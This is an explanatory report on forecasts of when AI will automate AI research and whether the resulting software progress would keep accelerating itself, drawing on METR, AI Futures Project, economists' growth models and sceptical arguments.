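S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

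S is software efficiency, or how much more ability a company gets from the same computation, and S′ is the rate at which it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI has automated three quarters of all tasks, the same staff can put four times as much labour into each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ set how much additional labour and computing power contribute to progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of research, and v is how readily better AI leads to more automation. Going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes about 67 times as much effective compute at the slow end of Kwa's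 range for v, and about 4.5 times as much at the fast end.

The starting values are educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on informally asking people. In the model, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, though METR gives the date as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research.

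Kwa's model delays automation by assuming that AI approaches 100 per cent automation without ever reaching it, that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that growth never becomes superexponential unless its inputs do. However, the model also uses the Cobb-Douglas formula from economics to combine labour and computing power, which makes automation come sooner because more computing power always helps, even when labour stays fixed. Lifland objected that with unlimited computing power the formula gives unlimited progress. Kwa answered that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant years, too little to affect the results much.

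The date depends mostly on β and v. Even a β of 0.9, close to the top of Kwa's range, moves the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from guesses. Some of them are borrowed from other forecasters, so the models agree partly because they share inputs. Kwa also doubts that the model can be tested on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

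The second equation has a useful consequence. In this model, AI multiplies the output of research labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f), and rearranging the equation gives:

labour uplift − 1 = (C × S ÷ E)^v

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kwa's starting values imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, uplift minus one doubles about every nine months at the midpoint of the range for v, every five months at the fast end, and every fourteen months at the slow end.

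### Dates from coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project built its preferred method on the same pattern. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the simplest version, which needs only three numbers: the current coding uplift, the doubling time of uplift minus one, and the uplift at which a company would have an Automated Coder. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. An engineer with 3x uplift gets two extra weeks of work done each week, twice as many as an engineer with 2x uplift.

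Kokotajlo's estimates were 2x, five months and 20x. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. The table shows how that date changes with other starting values and a faster doubling time, keeping the threshold at 20x.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
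|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 33 months, May 2029 | 23 months, July 2028 |
| 2x | 21 months, May 2028 | 15 months, November 2027 |
| 4x | 13 months, September 2027 | 9 months, May 2027 |

Starting from 1.2x instead of 4x delays the Automated Coder by 14 to 20 months. The 20x threshold matters much less. At Kokotajlo's pace, raising it to 32x, which the full AI Futures Model implies in the median case, would add only three and a half months, and raising it to 100x would add a year. The forecasters chose 20x because the full model does not allow for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

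The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

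The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if it had grown considerably. This is true if staff overstate the additional work they get done by a constant factor. But if they overstate their total output by a fifth, true uplift would have risen from about 1.04x to 3.3x, and uplift minus one would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. A small error in an early survey, when uplift was close to 1x, can greatly change the measured rate of growth.

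In the full model, uplift minus one doubles at a roughly constant rate at first, then faster as AI approaches full automation of coding. AI's contribution to research also makes effective compute grow faster. Forecasters enter the current uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates when an Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo's final median in August was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation gives, because he took the full model's result and moved it one month earlier based on how *AI 2027* had fared.

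### Dates from revenue

The remaining method starts from the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Lifland and his co-authors fitted a curve relating revenue to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, and used the curve to find the corresponding score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and models were gaining about 15 points a year.

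Suppose an Automated Coder corresponds to 30 times today's revenue. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year would reach that level in about 18 months, while fivefold growth would take about 25 months. The forecasters expected growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company that kept its best model for research could have an Automated Coder without earning much from it.

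All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. He said he had chosen the numbers without calculating where they would lead. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may still have favoured numbers that supported their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own inputs for uplift. The methods also share projections of computing power and a simulation of research. An error in either would affect all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models would be.

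### How far uplift solves the problem

Using uplift avoids most of Kwa's objection about the shape of the curve. An engineer's uplift is finite when an Automated Coder arrives, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether an infinite time horizon makes sense. Reasonable guesses at that uplift give dates that differ by months. Kwa had suggested in February that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much more than time horizons do.

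The uncertainty is now mainly in the measurements. The Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if we start from METR's low figure of 1.04x with a five-month doubling time, and in May 2027 if we start from 4x with the faster doubling time. That three-year range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but each doubling could take longer than either forecast assumes. At nine months per doubling, the midpoint of Kwa's assumptions, a company that starts from 2x reaches 20x in about October 2029.

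Uplift is also harder to measure than a time horizon. METR can give the same tasks to each new AI, but nobody can observe how long a company's engineers would have taken to do a month's work without AI. The AI Futures Project therefore kept time horizons as one of the three methods it combined, though it gave uplift the most weight.

Some of the remaining gap between the two models comes from their different milestones. Kwa's 2032 date is for a considerably more demanding milestone than the 20x labour uplift threshold for an Automated Coder. Under Kwa's assumptions, 20x uplift corresponds to 95 per cent automation and 100x to 99 per cent, and getting from one to the other takes almost two years at the midpoint pace.

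### Condition and retraining time

The forecasters first stated explicitly in August that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had given these little thought, and some had assumed there would be none. A small part of the change in dates since April may therefore come from clarifying what was being forecast.

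Readers have to adjust for policy themselves. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 50 per cent chance of arriving by November 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a slowdown would prevent this would put the actual probability at about 40 per cent.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
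| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | | New model with smaller early speedups |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Uplift and revenue added |

The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In August, Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, whose median for the superhuman coder was December 2028 when his own was 2030, and he was glad that he had. Brendan Halstead, the third author, reduced the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 per cent to 60. Lifland's distribution had by far the longest tail, with a 10 per cent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. In a reply to readers on the AI Futures Project's website, Lifland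 guessed that much of the gap between him and Kokotajlo came down to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that current progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

The August version also added the time needed to train new models. In the earlier version, a better algorithm immediately improved the AI doing the research, but a company usually has to train a new model before it benefits. Suppose research is going ten times as fast as it once did and a training run takes three months. During the run, the company makes discoveries that would once have taken two and a half years, but the old model keeps doing the research until the new one is ready.

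Including this delay slowed the simulated takeoff, the period between the Automated Coder and more advanced milestones, and made very fast takeoffs less likely. It had less effect on the date of the Automated Coder, because AI progresses little during a single training run before then. Halstead suspected that the model omitted other unavoidable delays. For his own forecast, he gave each simulation a 25 per cent chance of requiring takeoff to last at least six months.

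### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters moved their dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7x speedup of overall progress from AI. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

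All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

| Method in November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
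| Extend growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November | February 2027 |

For the February 2027 figure, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to learn from new data if the model's structure is right. But hardly any simulations had predicted such a large speedup, so the result depends on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had considered unlikely. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speedup of 1.2x in May. They looked for faults in the model that could explain the surprise, but reached no firm conclusions.

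METR's February model would have done little better. The midpoints of Kwa's ranges imply that by November AI was making research labour about 2.3 times as productive, but software research only about 1.2 times as fast, because labour has a small weight in the model. Even the most favourable end of every range gives a speedup of only about 1.8x, and only for software. If labour had the weight of 0.55 that Greenblatt has suggested, the same 2.3x gain in labour productivity would make software research about 1.6 times as fast. METR's November estimate may therefore mean both that AI has automated more of the work and that labour matters more than Kwa assumed.

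Tadepalli (2026) offers a further explanation in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, so some of the acceleration attributed to AI could come from the additional computing power. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If progress is now twice as fast, that leaves about 1.6x for everything else, close to the AI Futures Project's estimate, but it leaves almost nothing if the true acceleration is 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range. The forecast therefore depends more on the total acceleration than on how much of it came from computing power.

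The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He was cautious because small changes in the rate of acceleration can make a large difference to the date (*Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz 2026). The uplift table shows the same effect. With a start of 1.2x, cutting the doubling time by six weeks brings the Automated Coder forward by ten months.

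The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other work. Tadepalli points out that METR's report does not cover this. People who expect a long delay often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which faster AI research does not automatically supply.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tried a related change to the November model. It separates the skill of predicting which small experiments will work at a larger scale from the skill of telling whether a better test score reflects a better AI. Companies can grade the scaling predictions and train AI to improve them, but it is much harder to grade whether a score reflects real value. If AI improves at both by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If it improves at the harder skill by only 0.5, the date moves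 to February 2029. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, and METR's measurement of Anthropic's overall pace cannot show whether it is right.

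## Whether faster research would keep accelerating itself

Once AI does all of a company's research, every improvement in software gives the company more AI researchers, or better ones. Progress then keeps speeding up only if this workforce grows fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Economists compare the two effects using an equation they first developed for human inventors. The data are poor, and the results disagree on whether progress would keep speeding up.

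### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, which Kwa's model calls S, and let R be research input, which for now means the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues use the standard form:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. As in Kwa's model, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once A has doubled.

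A company with human researchers can raise R only by hiring. Under full automation R rises with A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort.

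If β is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If β is still 1 but r is 0.8, each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, so the next takes about 15 per cent longer. The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace of software improvement in the calculation by Chan and colleagues.

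| r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 1.1 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 18 months | 91 months |

If r is 1.2, acceleration is fairly gentle. Progress becomes ten times as fast only after software has become 100,000 times as efficient, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. A value below 1 would still allow a burst of progress, because r determines whether a speedup grows or fades, but not how large it is at the start. If automation made research ten times as fast on the day it arrived, the ten doublings in the bottom row would take about nine months instead of seven and a half years.

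### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data on efficiency and research input. If both have grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of input. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Small differences in the measurements therefore matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve, which range from 1.5-fold a year (for small models) to tenfold. If research input triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

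Published estimates of r vary almost as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by two teams at the research organisation Forethought (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden).

| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
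| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

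Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, and it shares the weaknesses of the others. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to better software probably came from more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high for an explosion in which the stock of chips barely grows. Other omissions lower the estimates. For example, most ignore improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. Most also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one.

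Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields of AI and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, for an r of about 1.4. Each doubling would take 24 per cent less time than the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, and economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would still keep accelerating, but the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. The implausibly high λ suggests that the data cannot separate λ from β very well.

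Forethought's researchers have done the most to work out what follows if r is high. Eth and Davidson concluded that if AI fully automated the research, software progress might well accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden simulated how large the explosion would be. They drew r, the initial speedup and the remaining room for improvement from broad ranges, and let r fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

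### A threshold before full automation

Full automation is hard to study because it has not happened, so Cunningham and eight other economists looked for a condition that people could check today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips.

In their calculation, a company's models gain about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1 per cent, so a full point must increase it by about 15 per cent. This assumes that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes software 1 per cent more efficient (r = 1).

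Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain per point over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which would be only 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

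A loop of this strength would still matter. If a company permanently increased its own research effort by 1 per cent, its software would eventually be about 2.4 per cent more efficient instead of 1 per cent, because each gain would help produce another, smaller one. The return also appears to have risen recently, which the average over 16 points doesn't show. If Anthropic's models gained nine points, their usual pace, in the seven months when reported uplift went from 1.25x to 4x, the return was about 13 per cent per point. This estimate is probably also too high, since the later survey concerned an unusually strong model and research speeds up less than coding.

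METR (2026) published a summary in which two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

A million AI researchers would still have to share their company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training runs of released models used only 10 per cent. If progress depends on running more experiments, additional researchers will mostly wait for computing time.

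In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. The baseline version of their estimate uses the total computing power available for research and suggests that researchers substitute for it easily. The other version measures that computing power relative to the size of the leading models and suggests that the two inputs are complements, so a shortage of computing power would limit progress no matter how many researchers there were.

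Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips while the largest models also take ten times as much computation to train. The baseline version counts this as ten times the computing power for research, while the alternative version counts it as no increase, because the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Companies already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions, but the benefits of some methods appear only at full size. Better algorithms alone do not remove the problem, because they reduce the computation needed for experiments and for the leading training runs in the same proportion.

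A related objection is that past software improvements may have depended on growing computing power. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs a lot but small ones only a little. If most good ideas are like this, a company with a fixed stock of chips will soon gain little from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues answer that researchers may have found so many ideas of this kind because they were looking for them. While chips were plentiful, they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs. An AI workforce short of chips would have a strong reason to, though nobody has shown that such methods exist.

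### Tasks that AI cannot do

Amdahl's law limits the speed of research for as long as people have to do part of it. How tight the limit is depends on how easily additional work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Economists measure this with an elasticity, σ. At a σ of 0, every task needs a fixed share of the effort. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI. With unlimited AI labour, and a fixed human staff that does only the remaining tasks, research input can grow by at most:

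(1 − share of tasks automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Most that research input can grow, σ = 0 | Most that research input can grow, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | About 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | About 134,000-fold |

The last few tasks are a serious obstacle in the left column but hardly matter in the right column once AI does 90 per cent of the work. The available data do not show which column is closer to the truth, and Tadepalli's range for σ is 0 to 0.83.

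The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimated how fast this happens, using METR's time horizons and the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks. On the central estimate, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do each time its time horizon doubles. At that rate, even the limit in the left column would grow 2.5-fold with each doubling. But it is doubtful that a job such as deciding what a laboratory should study belongs on the same scale as METR's software tasks.

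Tadepalli's model separates the range of tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on each. The usual equation treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people slow the research down. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more of them.

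Each requirement has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the efficiency of AI labour. In 200,000 simulations covering the uncertainty in the data, both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. A shortage of AI labour is therefore more likely to stop the acceleration than a shortage of tasks AI can do. The model leaves out experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection about chips. It also counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency, and never reaches full automation.

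Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could produce a spurt of progress that then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45 per cent, and making it infinitely efficient would cut the total only by half. The early gains would look like the start of an explosion. Davidson and three co-authors found in 2026 that an explosion is possible in principle even when some tasks resist automation, if AI automates research on both software and chips quickly enough.

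### New models take time to train

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves out the retraining delay that the AI Futures Model now includes.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much such a delay changes the mathematics. In the simple equation, any r above 1 makes A infinite on a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the curve shows how violent the acceleration would become before something stopped it. If improvement comes in steps, A can become infinite only if the steps get shorter and shorter without limit. With a minimum length for each step, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth may still be faster than exponential, but it does not head for a particular date. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but the values are not generally comparable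 with those above.)

Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the time between improvements, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. If each generation of AI is 50 per cent better than the one before and a new one arrives every six months, AI improves 2.25-fold in a year. If automation shortens the cycle to one month, AI improves about 130-fold in a year. If the cycle cannot get any shorter, growth continues at that rate.

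In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar limit from a number like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle, and below 1 its effects die out. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how many chips or researchers the company adds. More chips and researchers speed up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model they do not change whether progress keeps accelerating itself. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, and an explosion could begin too slowly for anyone to notice.

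Companies can reduce the delay by improving an existing model with further training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient training to produce a model of the same ability in less time. But a company that uses a twofold efficiency gain to halve its training time cannot also use that gain to train a better model. Ord adds that the quickest improvements, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, probably run out soon. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods can help.

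### Ideas get harder to find

In farming, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. This has probably happened in AI too. Researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

This objection is already in the equation as β, so it rules out an explosion only if r is below 1. Supporters of the explosion hypothesis point out that an AI workforce could grow at an unprecedented rate. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the present pace of efficiency improvements, it would grow 100-fold within months or years of full automation. The number of researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow that much. But the equation may not hold for such fast growth, because economists have tested it on fields that grew by a few per cent a year, and some problems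 have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available.

METR ran a small test of AI agents doing more of the searching, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues think this suggests that agents quickly use up the easy ideas. The result comes from a single run on one narrow problem. It also shows what one model can do with a larger budget, whereas in the feedback loop a better model takes over each time.

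Burtsev's model combines both views. As a line of research approaches its limits, further gains get harder, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. An explosion could therefore be strong but then stop until someone finds a new approach with more room for improvement. Burtsev also shows that companies could together sustain an explosion that none could sustain alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1.

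### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, but does not expect an intelligence explosion soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop from AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam doubts that even AI that improved itself without human help would set off a runaway process.

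Naam argues that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and large gains on benchmarks bring much smaller gains in research. Keeping up the present pace also takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. In that case, companies could automate more and more of their research without progress getting any faster.

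Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to illustrate the strength of the loop. With their inputs, if the loop is five to ten times too weak to keep research accelerating, each point on the capabilities index adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Research would then have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points gained since early 2025. That is far below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but close to the research speedup of about 1.77 in Kwa's worked example. A speedup of 1.77 would mean that the loop is about four times too weak.

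Naam's claim about the average of the past two years is therefore well supported. It is weaker as a forecast, because the average is a poor guide to what the next point will add when AI is taking over more of the research. Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and people, but it makes Naam's lower figures harder to defend. Naam also asked for better data and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

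### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Both transformed society, but over decades and with people remaining in control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limits on speed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Developers of self-driving cars have to gather experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, and cleverer software cannot speed this up much.

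Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI developers already rely heavily on AI. They accept that AI might greatly speed up progress in methods, but expect its role to keep growing gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They also doubt that more research brings proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems.

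Much of this is compatible with a software explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology in general very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think rapid gains are more likely at first in areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, than in the economy as a whole. A company could make years of progress in AI methods in a few months while hospitals and factories changed at their usual pace.

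The slow adoption of new products is a weaker objection to the feedback loop itself, because a company can use its own model for research without any customers. The crowding argument does apply, because millions of copies of one model have the same training and may well pursue the same ideas. In the growth equation, λ would then be low, and progress would speed up very little even if the workforce grew enormously.

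## What AI companies' records show about faster research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look so far at whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from mid-August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

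### How METR measured the pace

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of progress at the later rate would have taken about 1.9 years at the earlier one.

That interval applies to one way of analysing the data. Other choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores less reliable. METR's overall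 judgement was a range of 1.3 to 3.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

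The single-jump argument dates from the spring, when Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have taken more computing power than the trend for Anthropic's models would suggest. Leaked information had described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Anthropic might also have tuned the model to its internal tests. In the example above, a normal year's gain of 10 points plus a single jump of 9 would also give 19, but the next year's gain would be only 10. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell. The later internal models' scores are evidence against a single jump, but there are few such models and the scores come from Anthropic.

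### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. If overall progress is twice as fast and the 80 per cent is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), the speedup that the AI Futures Project used in November. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.2 times as fast.

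METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI now sustains most of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Computing power for experiments is a separate input, however, and Tadepalli's calculation suggests that it could explain part of the change.

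A new training method could also speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration.

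METR had data that could help separate these causes, including Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and records of the computation Anthropic used for each kind of training. If algorithms improved faster while staff numbers and computing power for experiments kept to their old trends, AI would be the natural explanation. However, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Readers therefore cannot see the argument for the 80 per cent figure.

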